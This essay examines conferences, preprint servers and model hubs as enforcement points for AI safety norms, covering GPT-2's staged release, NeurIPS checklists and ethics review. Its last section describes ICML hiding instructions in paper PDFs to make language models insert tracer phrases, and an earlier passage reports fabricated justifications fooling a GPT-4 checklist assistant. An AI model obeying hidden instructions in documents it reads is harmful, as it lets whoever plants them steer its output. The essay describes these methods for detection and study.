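# Conferences, Preprint Servers and Model Hubs as Enforcement Points for AI Safety Norms

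## What it takes for a venue to enforce a norm

AI research reaches its readers mostly through conferences and preprint servers, and publicly downloadable AI models reach their users mostly through websites called model hubs. Each of these venues can refuse work, which makes it a possible enforcement point, a place that work must pass through and where someone can check it against a norm and turn it away. A norm here is an expected practice that no law need require, such as describing how a result could be misused, or reporting a security flaw, before publishing it, to the people who can fix it. Whether such refusals can make safety practices binding in effect without a law depends on who needs the venue and what its staff can see.

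### Conferences, preprint servers and hubs

A machine learning conference is a publisher as well as a meeting. Researchers submit papers by a deadline, other researchers review them, and the organisers accept some and reject the rest. The best-known is NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, which in 2026 runs from 6 to 13 December in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris. Volunteers organise it (NeurIPS, 2026). Acceptance mainly gives authors standing. MCML (2026), a machine learning research centre in Munich, announced that its researchers had 110 papers at this year's conference, 94 of them in the main programme, and hiring committees and funders count papers in much the same way.

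A preprint server posts papers before peer review, or without any. arXiv is the one that matters for AI, and it also serves physics, mathematics and several other fields. Authors use it because it puts a dated, free, public copy of their work online long before a conference could. Volunteer moderators screen the submissions. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gave a record 40,363 submissions for September 2026, roughly 1,350 a day and about twice the figure for September 2024. arXiv is leaving Cornell University (interview in CERN Courier, *At the bend in the curve*, 2026) to become an independent nonprofit, and Boboris (2026) announced $17.2 million from three philanthropies to support the change.

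A model hub stores the files of AI models and lets other people download them. The important file holds the weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone with the weights of an open-weight model can run it on their own hardware without asking the developer. Hugging Face runs the largest hub; Civitai is a smaller one known for image models. A developer could put the files on a private server instead, but users look for models on the hub and their software fetches them from there. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a set of slides from a Harvard lecture, includes a timeline of key open-weight models from Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 to GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and every model in it links to a page on Hugging Face.

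### Four conditions

For the threat of refusal to change what people do, four things have to hold:

1. Most of the work in question passes through the venue. A rule at one conference does nothing about papers that go elsewhere.
2. The checker can see a breach. A missing paragraph is obvious. Whether the authors warned a software company before they submitted is not, unless someone asks for proof.
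3. Refusal costs the author or developer something they care about.
4. The outside option, meaning the next-best route to an audience or to users after a refusal, is clearly worse.

Wide coverage and a poor outside option often go together, but a venue can have the first without the second. Nearly every open model might sit on one hub because it is convenient, yet that hub would have almost no leverage if a developer it turned away could have the same files on another site by the afternoon. Conferences have a milder version of this problem. Some journals accept papers all year round, and NeurIPS (2026) announced in October that 88 papers from three of them would be presented at this year's conference. An author who dislikes a conference's rules can therefore reach much of the same audience through a journal, unless the journal has the same rules.

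The last three conditions fit into one inequality. Let *p* be the chance that the venue catches a breach and *L* the loss from refusal to someone with no other route. Let *O* be the value of the outside option, and *g* what the author gains by ignoring the norm (time saved, say, or a model that more people want). A self-interested author follows the norm when

*p* × (*L* − *O*) > *g*

In an invented example, an author gains 1 by breaching a norm, loses 10 if caught, and has an outside option worth nothing. If the venue catches 2% of breaches, the expected loss is 0.2, which is less than the gain, so the author ignores the norm. If it catches 50%, the expected loss is 5, so the author complies. But if the outside option is worth 9.5, the author loses only 0.5 even when detection is certain, and ignores the norm again.

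Rearranging shows that a venue needs a detection rate above *g* / (*L* − *O*). In the same invented case, that threshold is 10% when the outside option is worthless, 20% when it is worth 5, and 50% when it is worth 8. If the outside option is worth 9 or more, no detection rate is high enough, so the venue gains nothing by recruiting more reviewers. It would do better to persuade its rivals to adopt the same rule.

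The inequality makes some crude assumptions. One is that the checker never refuses compliant work. If compliant work is refused with probability *q*, complying protects the author less, and the left-hand side shrinks to (*p* − *q*) × (*L* − *O*). With detection at 50% and mistaken refusals at 45%, again invented figures, the author in the example is back at 0.5 and has no reason to comply. Hurried volunteers judging something as vague as "potential for harm" could plausibly produce a gap that narrow. The inequality also assumes that refusal comes before publication. A hub usually acts on a model that is already online, by which time the developer may have reached most of their eventual audience, which would make *L* much smaller than it looks. Finally, the inequality applies only to people who need deterring, and many people follow norms they agree with whether or not anyone checks.

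### Paper, conduct and harm

Suppose a conference starts requiring a paragraph on possible misuse, and a year later every paper has one. Counting the paragraphs measures compliance. Finding out whether the rule led researchers to act differently, such as by dropping a project, holding back a dataset or warning a company, requires comparing what they did before and after the rule, or with and without it. Showing that the rule reduced harm requires evidence that fewer people were hurt or that attackers found their work harder. People who argue about venue rules tend to confuse these three effects, usually by citing the number of paragraphs as evidence that harm was avoided.

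The slide worried at least some of the people who wanted such rules. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) recommended that all conferences require impact statements, which describe the possible social consequences of the research. But it warned that the statements would be counterproductive if they became an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research. The aim was for researchers to think about consequences before starting a project, rather than write something at the end to avoid desk rejection, which is refusal by the organisers without a decision on scientific merit. A deadline-day check of the finished paper can't show whether that early thinking took place, so the thinking fails the visibility condition, one of the four, even when the statement meets it.

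A venue can also change conduct without preventing harm. After a hub removes a model, the uploader may stop uploading such models while existing copies stay in use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged in the *International AI Safety Report* that removal from a hosting platform is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Motivated ones can still get the model if anyone has stored or rehosted it. Removal might therefore reduce one kind of harm substantially and leave another unchanged.

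### GPT-2 and the argument over publication

AI researchers had long published nearly everything, and most were proud of it. Publication became a safety question on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 that it would not release in full. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (weights) and could continue a piece of text for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and phishing. The company published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, and called this an "experiment in responsible disclosure". It admitted that other researchers were able to reproduce the work, but hoped that fewer groups would do so at first and that the field would have time to talk.

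By May OpenAI was calling its plan staged release, which meant publishing a family of models from small to large and studying the effects of each before releasing the next. It released a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August, while selected research partners studied the full model. Other groups could already build such models themselves. In August OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had published a full-size model, and two teams, one at Hugging Face and one at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, had adopted staged release themselves. When OpenAI released the full model that November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but added that it could not be aware of every threat and that motivated actors could build such models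 without any release.

This is thin evidence about enforcement, because no venue refused anything. One developer held back its own model, and a handful of others chose to go along for some months. The absence of visible misuse doesn't settle much either, since staging may have worked or GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to be useful to criminals. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as the text got more coherent. The episode does show that several groups with the means to publish a risky model could all hold off for a while without the threat of a penalty. It is unclear whether that restraint would last with more groups and more money involved.

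OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model drew heated reactions. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended it, while many prominent researchers attacked it as futile or as a publicity stunt. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, tried to identify what the two sides disagreed about. They thought part of the disagreement was over risk, with one side worried about misuse and the other worried that secrecy would concentrate control over AI in a few rich laboratories. Another part was over how soon much more dangerous systems would arrive, because if they were coming soon, it might be worth building norms early, even ones that GPT-2 hardly needed.

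The remaining disagreement, over whether restriction works at all, matters most for venues. A sceptic expects that if enough people want a technology, some other group will build and release it anyway. This is the outside option again, at the scale of a whole field. Whittlestone and Ovadya replied that delaying even an inevitable release can be worthwhile, provided that somebody uses the time to build defences, as happens with software flaws.

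They also pointed out that biology and computer security had procedures and institutions for such decisions, while AI had little beyond each laboratory's judgement. Biologists had argued bitterly in public over two bird flu papers some years before. They asked publication venues and laboratories to experiment and share the results. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute went further in 2020, after two workshops held with the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society consortium. It proposed impact statements, which NeurIPS had just introduced, as well as publication requirements that rise with the risk reviewers see in a paper and a record of papers rejected as too risky.

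Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, provide the best evidence from the period on how much of this researchers would have accepted. In September and October 2019, they wrote to 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference, and 524 answered at least part of the questionnaire. Of these, 59% agreed that machine learning research institutions should practise pre-publication review, 20% strongly and 39% somewhat. Respondents were also asked what should be shared, and 84% said a high-level description of the methods "must be shared every time", while only 22% said this of the trained model.

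These figures suggest that most researchers saw no absolute duty to publish weights, which is more favourable to enforcement by model hubs than one might expect in a field so attached to openness. But the question about review described a norm or policy of serious discussion, inside firms, universities and governments, of the ethical implications of publishing. It did not mention conferences rejecting papers, and researchers who favour discussion may still resent rejection. The response rate was 17%, and respondents were more often academics, and less cited, than non-respondents. The answers also predate nearly every rule that conferences have tried.

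### How long the gap lasts

Open models still match closed ones within months, and the models are now far more capable than GPT-2. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows daily until the next strong open release; Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

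Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research group, found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months on its own general index in the first months of 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a longer lag for the best open model in cybersecurity, where misuse is a more immediate worry. All of these estimates compare publicly available models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

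A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor users, refuse requests and fix faults for everyone at once. On these numbers, such controls limit access to a given level of general capability for roughly three to six months. After that, an equivalent model can be downloaded. Its safeguards are easier to remove and, as Bengio and colleagues stress, nobody can recall it. Before the first download, the remaining checks are the developer's decision to publish and any requirements the hub sets for uploads.

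## Impact statements and checklists at machine learning conferences

Conferences started with a mild rule that required authors to write about the consequences of their work. Early in 2020 the NeurIPS organisers announced that every submission must include a statement of its broader impact on society, good and bad. They argued that machine learning was affecting more and more of life, so researchers should consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as useful products. The organisers have changed the rule a good deal since. Because they publish authors' responses for accepted papers, other researchers have been able to quantify the results.

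### From a compulsory statement to a checklist

The 2020 statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that it did not apply to them. The organisers asked reviewers to check that the statement was adequate. They promised in their FAQ not to reject any paper solely because of its statement, but warned in the call for papers that they might reject one on ethical grounds. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, thought this invited confusion about the statement's role. The two rules are compatible, since reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics review because of the research itself, however it was described. But authors who were short of time would probably have concluded that a few lines were enough.

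Submissions that omitted the statement seem to have faced little penalty. The programme chairs reported that about 9% of submissions had no statement, and that most included one about 100 words long. Accepted papers needed a statement in their final version, but adding one at that stage took little work.

The compulsory section lasted one year. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the 2021 chairs looked at a survey of authors, among other things, and concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in discussing it. The chairs replaced the section with a checklist inside the submitted file, which included a question on whether authors had discussed potential negative societal impacts. The discussion could go anywhere in the paper, but it now counted towards the page limit. The chairs allowed an extra page for this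 and other new requirements, but authors could use it for experiments instead.

The 2026 NeurIPS checklist has 16 questions, covering topics from proofs and error bars to the treatment of human subjects. NeurIPS (2026) warns in its paper template that it will desk-reject any paper without the checklist. *FormCoach* (2025), a paper posted in August 2025, includes a checklist with the same warning, so the rule is at least a year old. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" to each question and add a justification of one or two sentences. A "no" with a proper justification is "perfectly acceptable" and generally not grounds for rejection. NeurIPS (2026) does not require a separate section on broader impacts, according to its handbook for authors and reviewers, but authors should still consider possible harms.

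The organisers have therefore attached their automatic penalty to the omission that is easiest to see, a missing checklist. An author who leaves the checklist out risks the whole submission to save perhaps an hour. In the inequality given earlier, *p* is close to 1 and *g* is tiny, so nearly everyone should comply. An author who skips the discussion of harms and admits it by answering "no" is also certain to be caught, but loses almost nothing.

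NeurIPS warns in its checklist that reviewers will look unfavorably on a "no" to the questions about whether the claims match the results and whether readers could reproduce the experiments. It gives no such warning for the questions about broader impacts or safeguards.

### The safeguards question, step by step

Question 11, which bears most directly on open models, asks whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as pre-trained language models, image generators and scraped datasets. "N/A" means that the paper poses no such risks. In its guidance, NeurIPS tells authors to release high-risk models with safeguards that allow controlled use, such as usage guidelines, restricted access or safety filters. Authors who scraped a dataset should explain how they avoided releasing unsafe images. NeurIPS concedes that effective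 safeguards are hard to provide and that many papers need none, but asks authors to make "a best faith effort".

The question's wording is weak because it lets authors decide for themselves whether their release is high-risk, and lets them truthfully answer "yes" if the paper describes any safeguard, however ineffective. A licence that forbids misuse would be enough, even if nobody enforces it.

A "no" literally means that the authors are releasing something with a high risk of misuse and describe no safeguards for it. NeurIPS generally does not treat a "no" as a ground for rejection, but its Code of Ethics, which is printed in the handbook, says that such models should have safeguards. An honest "no" therefore comes close to admitting a breach of the Code. An author who wanted to avoid trouble would be safer answering "N/A", and a reviewer would need to know something about misuse to object.

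Reviewers, area chairs, senior area chairs and any ethics reviewers see the answer on safeguards, but none of them has the job of testing the safeguards themselves. NeurIPS asks reviewers to treat the checklist as one factor in their evaluation. The review form also has a question on whether the authors have adequately addressed limitations and potential negative impact, which a satisfied reviewer can answer with just "yes". The overall score runs from 1 to 6. The two highest scores are for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations, and the example given for a 2 includes incomplete treatment of such considerations. A poor answer on safeguards could therefore lower a paper's score if a reviewer gave it enough weight. A reviewer can also flag the paper for ethics review, which in extreme cases ends in rejection. If the paper is accepted, NeurIPS publishes the final checklist with it.

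In *MoMHa*, Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026) appear to have answered the safeguards question in good faith on a checklist with the 2026 wording. In their system, an AI agent repeatedly rewrites the code that constructs a language model's prompts and processes its outputs. They answered "yes" and described three layers of safeguards: a scan that rejects code containing dangerous functions, rules on which software components the code may use in each subject area, and a sandbox (a closed environment with time limits) in which the code runs. Under the previous question, on broader impacts, they wrote that somebody could use the method to search for harmful versions of such code. They added that their protections would not apply if a malicious person ran the results in an unrestricted environment.

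Both answers are candid, and the form is complete. A careful reader can infer from them that the safeguards mostly control what the system does while it runs as designed, and that the authors accept some remaining risk once others have the code. The checklist has no question about whether that risk is acceptable.

*Queries Knew More Than We Thought* (2026), a paper on segmentation (dividing images into meaningful regions), gives a more typical "no". It answers "no" on broader impacts on the grounds that the work addresses a technical bottleneck and any effects would be indirect. This fits the guidance from NeurIPS, which asks authors to point out direct paths to harm but does not require the inventor of a generic training algorithm to mention that it could help someone train a deepfake model faster.

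### Other conferences

Other conferences have different rules. In 2025, ICML required an impact statement but provided a stock sentence for authors who saw nothing particular to discuss, while ICLR, another large machine learning conference, made its ethics statement optional. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) notes that CVPR, the main computer vision conference, adapted the NeurIPS guidelines in 2022 but only "strongly encourages" authors to discuss consequences.

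The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences cover language technology, uses a checklist based partly on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist. It has 23 questions, and every author must answer the one on potential risks. The version for the 2025 EMNLP conference has no question on safeguards for release; the closest ones concern licences and intended use. ACL doesn't normally publish the answers, but it published them for every paper accepted at EMNLP 2025.

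An author with a risky model could therefore complete any of these conferences' forms without describing any safeguards, which probably matters more than the differences between the forms.

### What authors wrote in 2020

Ashurst and colleagues collected the impact statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 NeurIPS proceedings. The statements averaged 169 words, with a median of 138. The shortest was "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on the ethical analysis.

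The team counted opt-outs by treating any statement over 60 words as a real attempt and reading the other 361 by hand. They classed 185 statements, or 10%, as opting out. This includes 45 they found ambiguous, without which the rate would be about 7%.

Subject mattered much more than employer. The opt-out rate was 11% for papers with only academic authors, 9% for mixed teams and 7% for papers from industry alone, and the industry figure rests on just eight statements. The differences between subjects were far larger:

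| Main subject of the paper | Papers | Opted out | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

This is roughly the pattern one would hope for if authors were answering sensibly. Theorists were explicitly allowed to opt out, but three quarters of them wrote something anyway. Statements averaged 182 words in papers with only US affiliations and 135 words in papers with only Chinese affiliations. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that attitudes to ethics may differ, and also that some authors may find it harder to write in English.

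Authors were more willing to discuss benefits than harms, though the measure is rough. The team counted an average of 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative" per statement, and 1.3 for "strength" and 0.6 for "limitation". They note that an author who says a method could be used in healthcare may be praising it without using any of the listed words. The proceedings also contain only accepted papers, so the data can't show whether candour about harms hurt a paper's chances of acceptance.

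Nanayakkara and colleagues read the statements more closely. They sorted passages into themes, taking the statements in random order, and stopped at 300, when further statements added little. The most common theme was efficiency, in 30% of statements, followed by bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Effects on the media, mainly misinformation and faked images, came up in 6%. Authors often presented efficiency as a technical merit without saying whom it would affect. Some wrote that their work had no negative consequences, and others ended a favourable paragraph with one brief caveat, such as that any method of this kind might have military uses. About a fifth recommended ways to use the work, or AI in general, more safely.

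Still, the requirement led authors to discuss effects on society, which they otherwise tend to leave out. Nanayakkara and colleagues contrast their results with those of Birhane and colleagues, who found that influential machine learning papers very rarely discussed harms or benefits to society openly. The comparison is loose because the two studies covered different papers, but I'd expect a careful one to also show that more people write about harms when a form has a box for them.

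In 2020 Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed 50 researchers about impact statements for *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*. Most of the respondents had submitted to NeurIPS that year. According to Nanayakkara and colleagues, they showed "nonchalance" towards the statement, saw it as a burden and were unsure how reviewers would assess it. Ashurst and colleagues add that the vast majority spent less than two hours on it, and just under half spent less than one. However, 16% sought outside help, and some supporters of the requirement most valued the thinking it involved. With 50 respondents, these percentages are very approximate.

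### Whether the answers are accurate

A proper audit would have independent readers check each answer in a sample of checklists against the paper and whatever its authors released. Two later studies do part of this.

Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues offered NeurIPS 2024 authors a checklist assistant built on the language model GPT-4 (*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, 2024). For each of the 15 questions then on the checklist, GPT-4 received the author's answer, the justification and the paper, and returned comments and a score. Authors volunteered 234 submissions, and only they saw the results. GPT-4 marked at least 8 of the 15 answers as needing improvement on every checklist, and 12 or more on over half of them.

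It is more likely that GPT-4 was too strict than that each of those was a false answer, which would make the NeurIPS checklist close to worthless. Of 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 complained of inaccuracy and 14 of excessive strictness. In a consistency test, the question about the Code of Ethics had the least consistent scores, which varied about as much between repeated runs on one paper as between different papers. Neither GPT-4's scores nor the authors' reactions show the true share of wrong answers.

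The experiment is more informative about how authors respond to feedback that carries no penalty. Of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after, 70% planned changes. The most common plan, from 14 authors, was to improve the justifications on the checklist. Six meant to add details about experiments, data or computing, and two meant to correct a wrong answer. In 40 cases, authors ran the same paper through the assistant twice. They changed at least one answer in 22 of these cases, and three changed their answer on societal impact from "N/A" to "yes". More than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length.

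Goldberg and colleagues also tried to fool the assistant and found that fabricated justifications written by AI made it significantly more lenient. This is a serious problem for any conference hoping to automate enforcement. Current models would misread fewer papers than GPT-4 did, but they would also write more convincing false justifications.

The larger study, *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026), covers 3,214 published checklists from EMNLP 2025. Jinnath and Zhao report that 53% of main-track authors dismissed the question about potential risks. This figure seems to include many "N/A" answers, since they count only 223 "no" answers to that question. About one in six of those "no" answers had no explanation, the highest rate for any question.

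Across the whole main-track checklist, Jinnath and Zhao examined 2,074 "no" answers that needed a justification and judged 45% of the justifications inadequate because they were empty or had ten words or fewer. Word count is a poor test of whether a justification is honest, and researchers could easily use a language model to reach the minimum length that Jinnath and Zhao recommend.

Contradictory checklist answers are better evidence, because identifying them requires no judgement about quality. For example, an author might say that the work neither used nor created any datasets or software, and then say that the paper documents them. The body of the study reports such contradictions in 281 main-track checklists, or 15.5%, while its abstract puts the figure at 6% of all checklists. Even the lower figure is high for a mistake that the submission website could catch automatically. Jinnath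 and Zhao also found papers that answered "yes" on risks and pointed to a limitations section that discussed only technical shortcomings. They don't say how many, but this kind of false "yes" matters most for safety, and a reviewer would have to check the section to notice it.

Authors may also have a reason to overstate their compliance in checklist answers. Jinnath and Zhao cite an analysis by Magnusson and colleagues (2023) of 10,405 submissions to language technology conferences, in which papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. This doesn't show that reviewers penalize a "no", since better papers probably justify more "yes" answers, but an ambitious author might still avoid answering "no" in case they do.

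### Reflection without penalties

In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) had predicted much of this. They warned that researchers might come to see ethics as a box to tick at the end of a project, and that poor statements could give readers a false sense of security. Computer scientists mostly lack training in predicting social effects, which social scientists also find difficult. Writing the statement takes time away from the paper and barely affects acceptance. Researchers at companies may also feel pressure to mention only risks that don't embarrass their employer.

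The problem of expertise had arisen before, when a British research funder asked applicants in nanoscience to list the environmental, health and social risks of their projects. Very few mentioned environmental effects and none mentioned future effects on society. Most listed minor hazards, such as those in the laboratory. Applicants said afterwards that they had felt "out of their depth". Those who went further had brought in specialists from other fields.

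Prunkl and colleagues still thought that impact statements could alert researchers and policymakers to risks earlier and, over time, change how researchers choose projects. They suggested improving the statements through better guidance, outside experts, prizes for good statements, and making them count in peer review. *Atomist or Holist?* lists many flaws in the statements but also calls them a positive step towards acknowledging that people who build AI have social responsibilities.

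There is a reasonable case for impact statements even if most of them are bad. At two hours each, the 1,898 statements of 2020 took under 4,000 hours in total, or about two years of one person's working time. Only a handful of teams would need to reconsider a release to justify that time. The hope that publicity can replace penalties is the weaker part of the case. As far as Jinnath and Zhao know, the EMNLP authors were aware when they submitted that their answers would become public, and many still left the boxes empty.

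None of these studies shows that a statement or checklist led anyone to drop a project or change what they released. Nanayakkara and colleagues said in 2021 that it was too early to tell. They noted that authors seemed to have written their statements at the end, partly because much of the work was well advanced when NeurIPS announced the rule. Goldberg and colleagues observed authors changing their checklists and planning to change their papers. Ethics review came closest to changing a release in 2020, when the chairs accepted a few papers on condition that the authors revise the statement or remove a problematic dataset.

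NeurIPS could test whether the safeguards question affects how authors release their models. For example, it could send the question to a random half of authors some months before the deadline, then compare the two halves' releases. It already runs randomised experiments on its review process every year, with approval from an ethics board.

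## Ethics review and the penalties conferences impose

NeurIPS acts on checklist answers mainly through ethics review, in which specially recruited reviewers give a second opinion on papers that may cause harm. These reviews rarely lead to a penalty, though conferences are willing to punish some violations. In 2026, ICML and NeurIPS together rejected 675 papers because someone had misused AI in writing or reviewing.

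### How ethics review works at NeurIPS

Any reviewer can flag a paper, and so can an area chair, a more senior researcher who manages the reviews for a batch of papers. Volunteer ethics reviewers then take up to five papers each. In 2026 they had two weeks in July to review most of these papers, and NeurIPS kept some reviewers on call until mid-August for late requests. They assess the work's risks and harms against the Code of Ethics and suggest changes to reduce them. Authors can read these anonymous reviews in time to reply. The public usually can't, because NeurIPS doesn't label flagged papers, and when one is accepted, its authors decide whether to publish the ethics review.

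The Code covers the treatment of people and data during a project, the possible effects of the results on society, and ways to limit harm. A few rules are firm. Authors must pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum wage, and NeurIPS does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Most safety provisions are softer. For example, researchers "should consider" whether foreseeable misuse could injure or kill people, so someone who considers it and carries on has arguably complied. The section on mitigation is more concrete. It includes the release safeguards that are also on the checklist, and authors who expose a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures.

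Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS advise the programme committee, which decides whether to accept a paper. The conference told this year's volunteers that ethics review "is not a disciplinary or punitive process". In rare cases, the committee may reject a paper that grossly violates the Code, after considering the ethics reviewers' recommendations. After such rejections, NeurIPS has given authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

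The Code doesn't define a gross violation. One case from 2021 suggests that rejection can depend on practicality as well as severity. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, by Samy Bengio, Raji and colleagues, reports that the chairs rejected a paper because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the final deadline.

The organisers chose this mild arrangement deliberately. The 2021 chairs wanted to prompt reflection rather than police submissions. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, pointed out that laws and ethical standards differ between countries and that some authors have no access to an institutional review board, the committee that many universities use to approve research on people. They preferred to educate authors about possible harms rather than penalise them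 for technically important work.

### How many papers

NeurIPS organisers have published counts for four years:

| Year | Papers flagged | Share of submissions | Reported outcomes on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13 (sent to ethics review) | 0.1% | 4 rejected, 7 conditionally accepted |
| 2021 | 265 (main track) | 2.9% | 1 rejected, 8 conditionally accepted |
| 2022 | 474 | 4.4% | 4 recommended for rejection or conditional acceptance |
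| 2023 | 502 | 3.8% | None given |

The 2020 figures come from a statement by the organisers, quoted in the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2021). They look low partly because the chairs that year considered a paper's chances of acceptance before asking for an ethics review, a filter they dropped in 2021. The 2021 row leaves out ten flagged papers from a new datasets track, one of which the organisers rejected partly for ethical reasons. Luccioni and colleagues originally reported 500 flagged papers for 2022, but NeurIPS revised the figure to 474 a year later.

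Even if all four of the serious 2022 cases ended in rejection, there were only ten known rejections in three years, from roughly 29,000 submissions. NeurIPS doesn't appear to have published any counts for 2024, 2025 or 2026. The pattern was similar at ACL. Its *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) states that reviewers flagged 391 papers, of which 75 needed a full ethics review and four received a recommendation to reject.

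### Disagreement over what counts as a problem

Rejecting more papers would not necessarily have been better, because reviewers disagree about which papers should be flagged. In a 2021 experiment, NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two separate committees. The original committee flagged 23 and the duplicate committee flagged 22, but both flagged only three of the same papers. A paper flagged by one committee therefore had about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other.

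Two specialist ethics reviewers assessed each of 202 papers that year, and they too disagreed, in about 26% of cases according to Bengio and colleagues. In another 35% or so, both found no ethical issue. Some reviewers had flagged papers only because the results were badly presented. In 2022, reviewers flagged 115 main-track papers without choosing a category of concern, and the chairs found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of them. Late keyword searches in both years also found papers that nobody had flagged but that deserved an ethics review, on subjects such as facial recognition.

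In the inequality given earlier, *p* is low and *q* is uncomfortably high. If NeurIPS had automatically rejected every flagged paper, it would have punished many authors who had done nothing wrong and missed a good share of the papers it wanted to catch.

### What ethics reviewers ask for

*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) analysed all 96 public ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021, which covered 50 papers. Two thirds of the reviews recommended adding something, usually discussion or documentation. Only six recommended removing anything, such as an experiment in predicting whether people were attractive. About half called on authors to identify or discuss a problem, and 27% called for steps to reduce it.

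Authors replied to 56 of the reviews and were always open to at least some of the suggestions. One team agreed to replace a dataset that its creators had withdrawn, explaining that they had used it only because an earlier paper had. These are probably the milder cases, since the ethics reviews of 215 rejected papers remain private.

Some ethics reviewers argued that a problem shared by a whole subfield should not count against a single paper. One made this argument about a type of image generator that people could misuse. The argument is fair as a point about blame, but a conference that applied it consistently could never reject a paper for advancing a dangerous line of research.

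About a third of the 2021 papers included an impact statement, and Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231 of these statements. In 14% of the sample, authors blamed the harm on malicious users, and others left the problem to practitioners or future research. Only 11% proposed a way to reduce the harm, and five statements (2%) described something the authors had already done about it.

### What authors do after a rejection

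Rejected papers often turn up at another venue, and those from ICLR can be traced because it publishes all its submissions and reviews. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, found that the number of ICLR submissions with an ethics flag rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. They traced 446 flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or authors had withdrawn, and compared each with the version that appeared later.

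Nishi and colleagues saw no change related to the ethics concern in 217 of 446 papers. In another 153, the authors had mainly changed the wording. The other 76 papers, or 17%, had changes to the methods or procedures, such as removing details that identified people or restricting access to data. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version.

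The study probably overstates how often authors ignored a valid concern. If ICLR's reviewers are as erratic as those at NeurIPS were in 2021, many flags needed no response. The sample also excludes projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. But some of the 76 changes may have had nothing to do with the reviews.

Still, an author whose paper is flagged clearly has a good alternative, because they can submit the same work elsewhere a few months later to reviewers who know nothing about the flag. Nishi and colleagues suggest that conferences make authors disclose earlier flags in confidence when they resubmit, so that an independent ethics reviewer can look at the concern again.

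### Hidden phrases at ICML

In 2026 ICML had two policies on reviewers' use of language models. Policy A banned reviewers from using them. Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the work. Authors could insist on Policy A for their paper, reviewers stated a preference, and the organisers told each reviewer which policy to follow. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) stresses that every reviewer under Policy A had either chosen it or said that both policies were acceptable. ICML had warned in advance that it might reject papers submitted by reviewers who broke their assigned policy.

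The organisers then hid an instruction in each paper's PDF that a language model would read but a person would not see. It directed the model to include two particular phrases in any review it wrote. The organisers chose each paper's pair at random from a dictionary of 170,000 phrases.

The dictionary's 170,000 phrases form about 14.4 billion possible pairs (170,000 × 169,999 / 2), so the chance of drawing any given pair is well under the organisers' figure of one in ten billion. The risk of a false accusation is higher, because a person may use several of the phrases by coincidence. If every human-written review contained eight of them, for example, each would contain 28 pairs, and the chance that one matched the pair drawn for its paper would be 28 in 14.4 billion, or about one in 516 million. Across the roughly 53,000 reviews under Policy A, the chance of at least one false match would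 be about one in 10,000, which agrees with the organisers' estimate of 0.0001.

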